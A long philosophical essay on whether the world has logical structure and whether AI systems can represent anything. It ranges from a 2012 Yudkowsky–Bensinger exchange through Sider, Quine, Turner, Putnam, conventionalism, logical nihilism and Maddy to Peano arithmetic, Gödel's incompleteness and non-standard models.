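# Eliminativism about logic, intentionality and computation, and whether AI systems can represent anything

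## What is being denied, and why it bears on machines

Eliminativism about some kind of thing is the view that things of that kind do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists Holbach, who denied free will in 1770, and David Hume, who arguably denied that there is a lasting self. The best-known modern eliminativists deny that people have beliefs and desires. Three other versions are more general. One denies that the world has logical structure. Another denies intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief may be about the weather or a sentence about a bridge. A third denies computation. All three bear on artificial intelligence because engineers ordinarily say that an AI system carries out logical operations, represents its surroundings and computes.

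Defenders of logic, aboutness and computation usually concede that these need not belong to the basic structure of the world, but argue that ordinary physical processes are enough to produce them.

### The exchange of December 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a short version of that defence in a comment thread. On 5 December 2012 he had published *Mixed Reference*, a post on what he called the Great Reductionist Thesis, the claim that people can eventually express everything meaningful through a mixture of physics and logic. He added the condition that the expression be "in computable or logical form".

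One of the commenters was Rob Bensinger, who wrote under the name RobbBB and joined MIRI the following year. He asked what would violate the thesis, and offered five candidates: things that are vague at the ultimate level, properties that no language can express, true contradictions, there being nothing at all, and "Eliminativism about logic, intentionality, or computation". He explained the last in two ways. Perhaps the universe lacks logical structure, so that "and", "all" and "not" mark no real division in it. Or perhaps reference, the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it picks out, is impossible, in which case "AIs cannot represent, period". (His heading names computation too, but he did not say what denying it would come to.)

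Yudkowsky was mostly willing to agree that the thesis would be false if reality were like that, but he could not yet coherently imagine what would make any of the candidates true. If Bensinger specified what such a universe would be like, and how anyone could tell, the sharpened claim might well fit within physics and logic. His examples of claims that he thought could be true without harming the thesis included a denial of reference on which there is "no ontologically basic descriptiveness" and an eliminativism about logic "which still corresponds to a computable causal process".

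The demand for a clearer statement is fair. Yudkowsky compared the case to a believer in an irreducible soul who, when asked how the soul works and why brain damage matters, revises the claim until it describes something compatible with physics. But the believer is then defending a different claim. Yudkowsky also remarked that God, redefined as natural selection, no longer threatens reductionism. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether God as originally defined exists. Similarly, a softened denial of reference may be harmless, but that doesn't answer the original denial.

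The appeal to what one can coherently imagine also faces a difficulty. In the same thread, Yudkowsky's strict standard for whether a claim is meaningful was roughly whether one could build an AI able to represent it. He had a practical reason, since an AI that modifies itself and builds successors must keep track of how its successors' internal states correspond to reality. But someone who says that no AI represents anything rejects this standard, so it is a weak objection that the denial fails to meet it. Yudkowsky seems to have seen this, since he conceded that such a reality would falsify his proposed standard along with the thesis. Bensinger then suggested that the thesis might amount to what he called Expressibility, the claim that one could in principle construct an AI that models every fact. On that reading, the thesis assumes that machines can represent things.

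### Temperature and phlogiston

Everything in the exchange turns on the difference between saying that a thing is not fundamental and saying that it is not there. A thing is fundamental if it belongs to the world's basic structure, so that a complete description at the lowest level would have to mention it. Temperature is not fundamental. In a simple gas such as helium it fixes the average energy of the atoms' motion:

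½ m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2) kT

Here m is the mass of an atom, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, k is a constant of nature and T is the temperature. No single atom has a temperature, but the helium really is at 20 degrees when its atoms move in the appropriate way, and a thermometer can still measure that temperature. By explaining temperature this way, physicists carried out a reduction, which means they showed that a real thing consists in simpler things.

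Georg Ernst Stahl and the chemists who followed him held that a metal consists of its ore, or "calx", and phlogiston, which it gives off when it burns or rusts. Mètode's *Principles, elements and substances* explains that the oxygen theory reverses this, so that the ore is the compound and smelting removes oxygen from it. Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist, and they did not look for smaller things that it might consist of.

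Sometimes scientists keep one idea and reject a neighbouring one. Yudkowsky recounts in Read the Sequences' *Reductive Reference* that Sadi Carnot formulated a precursor of the second law of thermodynamics by assuming that heat is a fluid passing from hot things to cold ones. Physicists later rejected the fluid but still accept that heat exists.

Philosophers of mind were slow to distinguish eliminating mental states from reducing them to brain states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Rorty seemed to claim in 1965 both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that he could not hold both claims. Two years later, Steven Savitt distinguished theory changes that keep an old entity under a new description, as with light, from those that drop it, as with demons. W.V.O. Quine had doubted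 that there was any interesting difference between the two.

Quine's doubt has some support in the history of chemistry. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that phlogiston was as real to eighteenth-century French chemists as any other chemical substance, since they obtained it through laboratory operations and included it in their tables of chemical affinity. The essay *Lost in Innovation* points out that modern chemistry explains combustion by the movement of electrons, whose role resembles phlogiston's. So did phlogiston not exist, or did chemists misdescribe something real? Stephen Stich, a philosopher who had earlier argued against the existence of beliefs, came to think that no principle settles how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing.

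This makes some verdicts arguable, but eliminativism and reductionism remain different claims. An eliminativist has to show that a concept sets certain requirements and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting them, while a reductionist has to show that something does meet them. When a case is close, it helps to state the requirements first. One fairly clear requirement for representation is that whatever represents must be able to get things wrong.

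Yudkowsky's reply answers the first of the two claims. If there is merely no *basic* descriptiveness, then reference can be real without being basic, as temperature is, and he can accept that. The stronger claim is that reference, like phlogiston, does not exist. Pointing to a computable causal process does not answer this claim, because the eliminativist already accepts the process, just as Stahl's opponents rejected phlogiston but agreed that metals burn. A defender of reference needs to explain how the process amounts to reference, as the gas equation shows how motion amounts to temperature.

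Yudkowsky had already distinguished explaining a thing from explaining it away in March 2008, in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*. He wrote that science removed the gnomes from the mine but left the rainbow where it was. He also gave a test, which is whether tracing the causes of a belief leads back to the thing believed in. Your belief that you are wearing socks traces back to socks, but if you believe in a lake because you saw a mirage, there is no lake among the causes. *Mixed Reference* repeats the warning against confusing the two kinds of explanation, and adds that a reduction takes hard work and can't be completed just by announcing it. In the case of reference, that work is to show that a complete explanation of why people say "this state is about Paris" would have to mention a state that is about Paris.

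### Gauges, voltages and words

A fuel gauge illustrates most of the vocabulary. A float in the tank moves an electrical contact, which changes the voltage in a wire and turns a needle on the dashboard. The needle's position is a representation, a state of a system that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. The position stands for one particular tank, and its content is what it represents about that tank, for instance that the tank is a quarter full. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, here the angle of the needle. If the float sticks while the tank empties, the content becomes false although the needle has not moved. Causal dependence alone does not make this kind of error possible. A puddle shrinks in hot weather, but a large puddle on a hot day does not misrepresent the temperature.

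A fuel gauge is about the tank because engineers printed its marks and drivers read them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The driver's own belief that the tank is nearly empty seems to be about the tank without anyone having to interpret it, which would be original intentionality. The claim that AIs cannot represent therefore covers at least two positions. A thoroughgoing eliminativist denies that anything represents, people included. A narrower sceptic grants that people have original intentionality but allows machines only the derived kind, so that a chatbot's sentence about Paris is about Paris only in the way the gauge is about the tank.

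A computation in the mathematical sense is an abstract set of states with a rule for moving from one to the next. A physical system that runs the computation implements it. Saying that a circuit implements a computation requires a mapping, which is a rule that matches physical states to abstract ones, such as "count anything above two volts as 1 and anything below as 0". A chip's designers chose its mapping, but nobody chose one for a brain or a rock, so it is an open question whether some mapping is the correct one and what would make it correct.

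A process can also be computable without computing. "Computable" means that a finite step-by-step procedure can work out the answer, as a Turing machine (the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936) does. Such a procedure can calculate the path of a falling stone to any practical precision, yet few people would say that the stone is calculating its path. Yudkowsky's "computable causal process" could be as simple as the falling stone. If the eliminativist denies computation as well as logic, the phrase alone does not show that the process computes.

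### How the denials come apart

A theory of mind can keep computation and give up content. Stich argued in 1983 that a scientific psychology should sort mental states by their syntax, meaning the physical form that determines their causal effects, and should ignore what they are about. He saw that this does not show that contents do not exist. Chairs and clothes are also poor categories for science, yet nobody doubts that there are chairs. William Ramsey went further in 2007, arguing that a certain class of neural-network models involves no inner representations.

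John Searle held nearly the reverse view. He argued that human thoughts have original intentionality but that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because somebody treats it as computing.

The denial of logical structure is separate from the other denials. An electronic AND gate puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. That regularity holds whether or not conjunction is a fundamental part of the universe, so a philosopher could deny that it is and still accept that the gate and the computer containing it exist. Conversely, a universe that held only thin gas might have fundamental logical structure but no representations.

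However, some philosophers define computation as operating on representations. On their view, anyone who denies that content exists must also deny that computation does.

### Neural networks

The machines now at the centre of the dispute are neural networks. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode the brightness of pixels or pieces of text, and passes them through layers of simple units. In the basic design each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total, for example by replacing a negative total with zero. In symbols:

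a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the fixed function. The result, a, is the unit's activation, which goes to the units in the next layer. The last layer gives the output. A language model also uses some more elaborate operations, and its output is a score for each possible next piece of text. The weights are set by training rather than by hand. A program compares the network's output with the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes the changes, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and the activations vary with the input.

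That description does not include content or reference, or specify which abstract computation the network implements beyond the arithmetic. Yet it is, in principle, a complete description of the network's inner workings. Engineers who have a model's files can read every weight and record every activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. They may also know what texts the model learned from and what its users do with it. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether some pattern of activations stands for Paris. They would then be disagreeing about whether the causal facts, including the machine's history and surroundings, determine what the machine computes and what its states are about.

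## Arguments that logic is not part of the world's basic structure

An engineer describing every weight and activation in a neural network will use the words "and", "not" and "every", and so will a physicist describing the particles in the hardware. Realists about logical structure think these words, like "charge", correspond to something in the basic structure of the world. Their opponents think the words belong only to our way of describing the world.

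### Sider's realism

The metaphysician Theodore Sider makes the most developed case for realism in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He starts from the idea that one true description can fit the world better than another. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore the colours and divide the universe along a diagonal, calling everything to the left "bred" and everything to the right "rue". They say nothing false, but their words miss the boundary between red and blue and so do not "carve the world at its joints", a phrase Sider adapts from Plato.

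Many philosophers accept this about predicates, which are words such as "red" or "electron" that describe things. Sider extends it to logical words, arguing mainly that we cannot do without them. Physicists have reason to believe in the structure of spacetime because their best theories need spacetime vocabulary. Those theories also need "and", "not", "all" and "is identical to", so Sider concludes that we have the same kind of reason to believe in logical structure. He leaves out "necessarily" and the "if" of everyday speech because he thinks fundamental science does not need them.

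Sider presents this as a reason that other evidence could outweigh, and I think the comparison with physics is weaker than it looks.<br>

Physicists in a universe without charge wouldn't need the word "charge", so our need for it is evidence about our universe. But anyone who wants to talk about more electrons than she can name needs "all", and she seems to need "not" whatever her universe is like. Our need for these logical words may therefore come from the act of describing the world rather than from the world itself.

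Another objection is that logical structure would require logical entities. Sider holds that "and" picks out something in reality but denies that it stands for an entity. Goldwater (2014), in *Sider's Third Realm*, argues that Sider cannot hold both views and needs a realm of logical entities like the one that Gottlob Frege placed alongside the physical and the mental. Sider answers that not every fact about the world is about which entities exist. Even a complete list of objects and properties would leave out which objects have which properties, and adding "having" to the list as another entity would not supply that information.

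### Which connectives?

A more specific difficulty arises when a realist tries to say which logical words mark the structure. "And", "or" and "not" express truth functions, which means that the truth or falsity of the parts settles the truth or falsity of the whole. "Not" and "and" together are enough to define "or":

A or B = not (not A and not B)

"Not" and "or" are likewise enough to define "and":

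A and B = not (not A or not B)

Either pair can express every truth function. For example, "A or B, but not both" is true in exactly two cases, so one can describe each case and join them with "or" to get "(A and not B) or (not A and B)". The same method works for any truth function that is true in at least one case, and "A and not A" expresses one that is never true. One can then use the definitions above to eliminate either connective, "and" or "or".

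A single connective is also enough. "A NAND B" is true unless A and B are both true, and it yields the others as follows:

not A = A NAND A

A and B = (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B)

A or B = (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B)

NOR, which is true only when both parts are false, can also be used to define all the other truth-functional connectives. Similarly, each of the quantifiers "all" and "some" can be defined using the other and "not". "Everything is F" means that it is not the case that something is not F, and "something is F" means that not everything fails to be F.

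If the world has logical structure, that structure could be made of "not" and "and", of "not" and "or", or of NAND. Each set allows a physicist to state exactly the same theories, so no observation could favour one of them. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which set is the real one, and that it was a mistake to talk of logical joints in nature.

Sider finds these questions uncomfortable but doesn't dismiss them. In symposia on the book, he allows that a description that uses ill-chosen concepts may be true, and in a sense equivalent to the right one, yet fail to match the world's structure. So equivalence alone doesn't settle the matter for him. "Green" and "blue" are interdefinable with Nelson Goodman's invented colour words "grue" and "bleen", which apply to green or blue things depending on when someone first observes them, but few people conclude that the two pairs are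 equally good.

Sider prefers an egalitarian answer, on which all the truth-functional connectives and both quantifiers may mark real structure. This makes the basic vocabulary redundant. He replies that we should avoid redundancy only where it explains nothing, and that picking one of several symmetrical candidates would be arbitrary. But "green" and "grue" are not symmetrical, so the colour example gives little help in choosing between "and" and "or".

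Another reply to the sceptic compares connectives to units of length. Distances are real, even though the metre is no more real than the foot. Perhaps the complete sets of connectives are likewise different ways of writing down one structure. But distances can be described without any unit, by saying which stretches of space are equal to which, and Sider sees no comparable description that underlies all the connectives.

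One could locate logical structure in whole facts. On this proposal, "a is F and b is G" and its long NAND translation express the same fact, and nothing in the fact corresponds to one connective rather than another. Sider objects that this leaves a pattern unexplained, since "c is F and d is G" and countless similar sentences seem to fit the world for the same reason, which is that F, G and conjunction recur. He also asks how finely one should distinguish facts. If any two equivalent sentences expressed the same fact, the proposal would also erase the difference between "green" and "grue". These are real drawbacks, but someone who accepts them can believe in logical structure without choosing a set of connectives.

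### A language without quantifiers

W.V.O. Quine designed a language that has no variables and no words for "all" or "some". It uses predicate functors, which are operators that turn predicates into new predicates. In *Ontological Nihilism*, Turner (2009) builds the language up step by step to see whether someone who believes there are no things could use it to state the results of science.

One functor joins "black" and "cat" into a single predicate, and another negates a predicate. A third, written ∆, turns "cat" into a complete sentence. The nihilist reads ∆(cat) as "it is catting", on the model of "it is raining", where "it" does not refer to anything. The nihilist then replaces "something is a black cat" with ∆(black & cat). This new sentence differs from ∆(black) & ∆(cat), which would be true if there were only a black dog and a white cat.

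Relations need more machinery. "Orbits" has two places, one for what orbits and one for what it goes around. Applying ∆ fills one place, so that ∆(orbits) does the work of "orbits something" and ∆∆(orbits) does the work of "something orbits something". To say that everything is orbited by something, one must also reverse the places, which is the job of a functor called inv. With ∼ for "not", the translation is:

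for every x there is some y such that y orbits x → ∼∆∼∆(inv(orbits))

Turner needs six functors, including one that adds an idle place to a predicate so that predicates with different numbers of places can be matched. With these he can translate any sentence of standard first-order logic that contains no names.

Turner argues that this does not rid physics of quantifiers, because ∆ is itself a quantifier. He imagines a man called Eustace who insists that nothing is blue, but says that the sky is "eulb", that eulb is a cool colour and that purple is a mixture of red and eulb. Eustace applies "eulb" exactly where everyone else would apply "blue", and all his other words have their usual meanings, so the sensible conclusion is that "eulb" means blue.

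Turner then shows that the same argument applies to the functor language. A quantifier in ordinary logic serves two purposes. It marks which places in a predicate go together, and it expresses that something exists. In Quine's language, inv and the padding functor serve the first purpose. Turner replaces them with ordinary variables, then combines ∆ with the device that binds those variables into one symbol, δ. The result is ordinary logic with δ in place of the quantifier "there is", and the nihilist uses δ whenever other people use "there is". So if Eustace's "eulb" means blue, δ means "there is". Since the variable-binding device doesn't express existence, ∆ must.

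If Turner is right, Quine's language still has quantification, in a different notation. The attempt to do without quantification then fails, but Sider's argument is also limited, because physicists' need for quantifiers or something equivalent doesn't show that the version with variables is the one that fits the world.

A more drastic nihilist could give each scientific claim its own unstructured sentence, P, Q and so on. Turner thinks this might really avoid quantification, but would leave too much unexplained. "Exactly two electrons orbit a proton" implies "some electrons orbit a proton", and ordinary logic explains why. If the first sentence becomes P and the second Q, nothing explains why P implies Q, and the nihilist must accept endlessly many such unexplained connections. In *On Doing Without Ontology*, Turner (2018) says he has lost some confidence in one half of his earlier dilemma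 for nihilists, and looks at a version of their view that might escape it.

Someone can deny that quantifiers fit the world's structure and still agree that there are electrons. Jeffrey Russell (2017), in *Quality and Quantifiers*, separates the nihilist's claim that there are no objects from a claim about what is fundamental, namely that talk of "all" and "some" objects is not a perspicuous way to represent the world.

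### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam used an example about counting to challenge the idea that quantifiers are part of the world's basic structure. In a small world with three individuals, a, b and c, one logician counts three objects. Another believes that any two or more objects make up a further object, their sum, so she also counts a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c, for a total of seven. Putnam held that neither is mistaken, because they use "object" and "exist" differently and the world doesn't require either use.

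The tradition behind this view goes back to Rudolf Carnap, who, according to Turner's *Metaontology*, thought that philosophers' questions about what exists were either meaningless or trivial. Eli Hirsch named the modern view "quantifier variance". In Sider's formulation, "there is" has several possible meanings that all obey the usual rules of inference, and none of them fits the world better than the others.

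The disagreement doesn't depend on the word "object". The second logician accepts "there are at least four things" and the first rejects it, and that sentence can be written with only quantifiers, "and", "not" and the identity sign. It is hard to believe that they mean different things by "not", so if they are talking past each other, the most likely reason is that they use "there are" differently.

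Sider's main answer is to ask what belongs in the basic description of the world if quantifiers don't. Someone might say that the world consists of properties spread over spacetime, but they would still have to talk about *all* the points or *some* region. If they speak of stuff rather than things, they can still ask whether any two portions of stuff make up a third, which is the same question that arose about things. If they say that the world consists of facts with no parts, they still have to show how physics could be written in those terms. Nobody has produced a working physics without quantifiers or a substitute for them, so Sider takes their indispensability as the best argument against variance.

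Sider grants that the ordinary English "there is" may be too loose to settle whether there are three objects or seven. Philosophers could then introduce a new language, which he calls Ontologese, and stipulate that its quantifier has the meaning that best fits the world. The question would have an answer in Ontologese, though perhaps one that is hard to discover. But the stipulation works only if such a meaning exists. Sider compares it to defining "dirt" as the chemical element in which trees grow, which fails because there is no such element. Ontologese therefore clarifies what a realist means but gives Putnam no independent reason to agree.

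Another objection to variance is that the two meanings cannot coexist in one language. Sider (2023), in *The new collapse argument against quantifier variance*, describes the usual version. Let ∃₁ be the quantifier of the logician who counts seven and ∃₂ that of the logician who counts three, and suppose that both obey the ordinary rules. If something is F in the first sense, we can name it d and write "d is F". The rules for ∃₂ then let us infer that something is F in the second sense too. The same steps work in reverse, so the two quantifiers are equivalent.

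The step that introduces d can be challenged. In the 2011 book, Sider offers variantists a reply to a related argument. On this reply, a speaker with the smaller count should deny that the other speaker's word for a+b is a name, because in her sense there is nothing for it to name. If she can say the same about d, the rules for ∃₂ don't apply to it. The collapse argument gives variantists a reason to say what counts as a name, but as usually presented it does not refute them.

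### Logic by convention

Conventionalists go further than variantists, because they explain all of logic by how people use words. A. J. Ayer wrote in 1936 that the truths of logic "simply record our determination to use symbols in a certain fashion". If so, "all horses are horses" is true because of how English speakers use "all", and the world needs no logical structure to make it true.

In a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but won't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add a similar premise about all three. This can go on forever,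 because writing down a rule of inference is not the same as using it.

In 1936, Quine used this difficulty to argue against conventionalism. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people cannot adopt them one at a time and must adopt general conventions. One of these might be that whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true, "q" is to be true. Now suppose that "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" are both true. To get from the convention to "the street is wet", a person has to reason that the convention's condition is met and that "the street is wet" is therefore true. That reasoning already uses the form of inference that the convention was meant to create.

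Jared Warren, who defended conventionalism in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), replies that people can follow a rule without stating it. Children draw conclusions from "if" sentences long before they can state a rule about them. If the conventions of logic are patterns in how people are disposed to infer, nobody needs to apply a stated convention to a case, and the regress doesn't start. Sider, who rejects conventionalism, makes a related point in its defense. A convention might directly make a third sentence true once two others are true by convention, without anyone having to infer this. The reply seems to me to succeed against Carroll and Quine, whose regress depends on conventions that people have to consult.

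The view that logical truths come from linguistic rules doesn't explain how following a rule could make a sentence true. Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from "A" one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer "B". Together, these rules allow any sentence to be inferred from any other. Sider concludes that laying down rules does not guarantee that they preserve truth. Warren accepts that any rules people really follow are valid in their language, and that tonk speakers' sentences would not mean what ours do.

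Sider also argues from the example "either it is raining or it is not raining". No convention can make it rain or make it not rain. If the only way to make an "either … or" sentence true is to make one side true, then no convention makes this sentence true. A conventionalist can deny that this is the only way, and Sider admits that he is relying on an intuitive understanding of what it would be to make something true by convention. His stronger point is that conventions help to make every sentence true, since "snow is white" would be false if it meant that grass is purple. Conventionalists therefore have to say what more conventions do in logic.

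Conventionalists also explain logic by facts about speakers, such as the fact that someone who accepts "p" and "if p then q" will accept "q". But this disposition itself appears to have an if–then structure. Penelope Maddy holds that the world already has enough structure to support a basic logic. A conventionalist who disagrees must describe people's habits of inference without assuming that those habits have logical structure independently of us.

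### Logical nihilism

Logical nihilists deny that there are any laws of logic. Gillian Russell (2018), in *Logical Nihilism*, sets out a case for this view based on counterexamples. The argument is that a law of logic must hold in complete generality, but no principle does, so there are no laws of logic.

Even "A, therefore A" seems to have exceptions. The sentence "This sentence is a premise" is true as a premise but false as a conclusion, so an argument that repeats it goes from truth to falsehood. Similarly, a sentence that is true only when it stands alone is a problem for the rule that any two truths can be joined with "and". That sentence and "snow is white" are both true separately, but the first becomes false when they are joined.

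A traditional logician will object that the example is illegitimate because it changes the context. Logicians handle sentences like "I am tired" by keeping the speaker and the time fixed throughout an argument. But they can't do the same with a sentence's position when the sentence is both a premise and the conclusion.

Russell also describes a way to resist nihilism, drawn from Imre Lakatos's study of how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. According to Leonhard Euler's formula for solids, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians can keep the theorem by adding a condition that excludes hollow solids. Logicians can likewise restrict their laws to sentences whose truth doesn't depend on where they occur, though Russell says the laws are then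 no longer absolutely general.

Philosophers use the name "logical nihilism" for more than one view. Vollmer (2019), in *On Logical Nihilism*, distinguishes Russell's thesis from Aaron Cotnoir's, which doubts that any formal system captures the inferences of natural language. Arazim (2022), in *Is There Any Logic at All?*, thinks Russell's version needs revision but is plausible overall, and that it suits philosophers who explain logical words by their role in inference.

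None of this is eliminativism about logical structure. Russell's sentences are troublesome because of where they occur on the page, and the world could contain conjunction and negation at its most basic level even if people could always construct such sentences. A conventionalist can also accept every classical law while denying that anything in the world's basic structure corresponds to those laws.

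### Notation and structure

The arguments from interdefinable connectives and from Quine's functors show only that no notation is privileged. They depend on translations that lose nothing, so the translations also keep whatever structure the original described. To conclude that logic is not part of the world's basic structure, the sceptic would have to show that structure is real only if one notation fits it uniquely. Sider looks for structure word by word, which encourages that assumption, but a realist can reject it.

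If quantifier variance were true, it would establish more, since the world would have no privileged division into a definite number of things. But Putnam's two logicians agree about "and" and "not", so their disagreement gives no reason to remove conjunction or negation from the basic description. Conventionalism threatens all the logical words. If it succeeded, it would show that we can explain the truths of logic without appealing to structure in the world, which would be a reason not to believe in that structure but wouldn't prove that it is absent.

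None of these arguments shows that the world has no logical structure, although Sider's appeal to indispensability doesn't prove that it has any. Even if an argument did show that conjunction is not fundamental, it would still be true that helium is light and inert, just as helium has a temperature although temperature is not fundamental.

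## Whether a computing process can supply logic

Besides answering objections, a believer in logical structure can say what in the physical world makes logical statements true. The philosopher Penelope Maddy looks for the answer in the structure of ordinary objects. Yudkowsky's answer combines causal links to things with the consequences of axioms, so it depends on how much axioms settle. Mathematicians have worked that out in some detail.

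### Logic in a world of objects

In *Second Philosophy* (2007) and *The Logical Must* (2014), Maddy treats the reliability of logic as a question for science. In *Logical Realism*, Sher sets out Maddy's theory alongside her own. Maddy starts from what she calls KF-structure, after Kant and Frege. A part of the world has KF-structure if it contains objects with properties and relations, if these combine by "and", "or" and "not", and if some situations reliably depend on others. Wherever the world has this structure, certain inferences lead from truths to truths. For example, if an apple is red or green and it is not red, then it is green.

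Maddy calls the logic of such a world rudimentary. It has the basic rules for "and" and "or", some of those for "not", "all", "some" and identity, and a little simple arithmetic. It also allows borderline cases, in which a statement is neither true nor false, so it lacks some familiar rules. Suppose B is true whenever A is, and B is false. Then A is not true, but it may be borderline, so it doesn't follow that A is false. Proof by contradiction fails for a similar reason. Logicians reach the stronger classical logic by treating every name as naming something and every predicate as having sharp boundaries. Maddy thinks this idealisation is legitimate where it doesn't distort the case at hand.

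Maddy's evidence that the world has this structure comes from physics and psychology. Physicists confirm that a chair is distinct from the air around it, because bonds hold the chair's atoms together and the atoms move as a unit. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists found that infants as young as four months pick out objects by their cohesion and continuous motion. Maddy concludes that human minds detect objects because humans live among them.

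An opponent could argue from the infant research that people are built to see objects, and so will describe the world in terms of objects whether or not it contains any. Maddy's best evidence against this comes from quantum physics. She argues that physicists have found that, at very small scales, the world does not consist of things that move along continuous paths, and that even the bare notion of an individual thing no longer applies. It is hard to see how they could have discovered this if people projected objects onto everything. But the discovery also limits where logic holds, because rudimentary logic is true only where there is KF-structure, and it is a contingent fact that there is any. According to Maddy, the rules of rudimentary logic seem necessary to us only because they are built into the way we think.

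On this account, logical structure is real but not fundamental, like temperature. The account has a gap, because physicists state quantum theory in mathematics that uses "and", "not" and "all" in the classical way. Sider could therefore say that some logical structure remains at the fundamental level even though the familiar objects do not.

Sher also notes that Maddy's explanation may not separate logic from other basic knowledge. "This is a dog, so it barks" might rest on the world and the mind in the same way as "this dog barks, so it barks or meows". Maddy doesn't mind, since she isn't trying to say what is special about logic. Sher is, and she holds that logical words stand for formal properties, which stay the same when any individuals replace any others. "There are some cats" attributes one such property, not being empty, to the class of cats. If a stone replaced each cat, the resulting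 class would not be empty either. Since the replacements can be merely possible individuals, Sher concludes that the laws of logic are necessary. Her conclusion is stronger than Maddy's, but it depends on claims about merely possible things, which physicists cannot check.

### Two apples times three apples

In *Mixed Reference*, Yudkowsky says a statement can be true because of physical things it is causally linked to, because of what follows from axioms, or because of both together. In his example, a table holds a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and someone says that the product of the two numbers is six. This depends partly on the apples, because taking one away would make it false. It also depends on mathematics, because the table holds only five apples and there are not six of anything on it.

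Yudkowsky explains how a speaker can truly say that the numbers of apples in the piles on a table multiply to six. Her words are about these apples because the apples cause her to see them. No particle is an apple particle, but "there are apples on the table" can be true because some arrangements of particles count as apples on a table and others do not. She counts each pile one apple at a time, never counting one twice, and then multiplies the results. The axioms of arithmetic determine the answer. The whole procedure takes a state of the table and returns a number, so saying that the number is six rules out many states. If there are two piles, they must contain one and six apples, or two and three, in either order.

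Yudkowsky treats claims about what would have happened in a similar way. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have" doesn't describe any arrangement of particles in the actual world, in which Oswald did shoot Kennedy. In his view, the claim is true if it follows from a causal model that fits the actual world, together with rules for changing one event in the model and recalculating the rest.

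Yudkowsky describes the logical part of this in two ways, as what validly follows from premises and as what belongs to a "model" that axioms pin down. A model of some axioms is a structure in which they are all true. Either description works for two times three, but the choice matters for arithmetic as a whole, because a computer can work out what follows from the axioms even if they don't pin down a model.

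### A machine that lists theorems

The usual axioms are those of Peano arithmetic. They state that zero does not come after any number and that different numbers have different successors. They also give rules for adding and multiplying:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

x × 0 = 0

x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x

The rules for multiplication reduce 2 × 3 to ((0 + 2) + 2) + 2, and the rules for addition give 6. Finally, by the principle of induction, if zero has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then every number has it. In the "first-order" version of the theory, "all" and "some" apply only to numbers, and induction covers only properties that a formula in the language of arithmetic can express. There is one induction axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many, but a program can recognise each of them by its form.

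A machine can list everything that follows from these axioms. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a proof, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Whenever it finds a proof, it prints the last line. With unlimited time and paper, it would eventually print every theorem, including 2 × 3 = 6. This is arguably the best candidate for a computable causal process that supplies logic.

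Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that such a machine leaves out some truths. According to Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, any consistent and sufficiently rich theory of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved if a program can recognise its axioms. Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turns claims about the machine into claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly if the machine never prints G. If the machine did print G, then G would be false, and a falsehood would follow from the axioms. Assuming that the axioms are true, this cannot happen, so the machine never prints G, and G is true. The machine never prints "not G" either, because "not G" is false. Adding G as an axiom produces a new machine, which leaves out another true sentence.

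One could respond that arithmetical truth is just provability, so G is not true. Wright (1994), discussing Michael Dummett's reading of Gödel, points out that the difficulty depends on a realist view on which every arithmetical sentence is either true or false, and that there are alternatives. But the response is awkward for someone who wants to derive logic from a machine's behaviour. Apart from the coding, G amounts to the claim that a particular machine never prints a particular string. If there is no fact about that, then there is no fact about part of the behaviour that everything else was supposed to depend on.

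### Numbers beyond the numbers

The axioms also don't determine what the numbers are. To show this, logicians add a new name, c, and the endless list of sentences "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on to Peano's axioms. Any finite selection of these sentences and axioms is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem, if every finite selection from a set of first-order sentences can be true together, the whole set can. So there is a structure in which all of Peano's axioms are true and c is greater than every ordinary number.

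The compactness theorem holds because proofs are finite. Gödel had shown that a set of first-order sentences has a model if no contradiction can be proved from it. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, so if every finite subset has a model, the whole set has one too.

Logicians call a structure like this a non-standard model. It begins with 0, 1, 2 and the rest of the ordinary numbers, but it also contains c, c − 1, c + 1, c + c and many more. Some non-standard models are countable, meaning that one could label their elements with the ordinary numbers. According to *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013), there are as many countable ones as real numbers. In some of them G is false, because a non-standard number meets the definition of a code for a proof of G although no actual proof corresponds to it. Adding every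 arithmetical truth, including G, to the axioms would exclude those models but not all non-standard models, since the compactness argument also works for the enlarged set.

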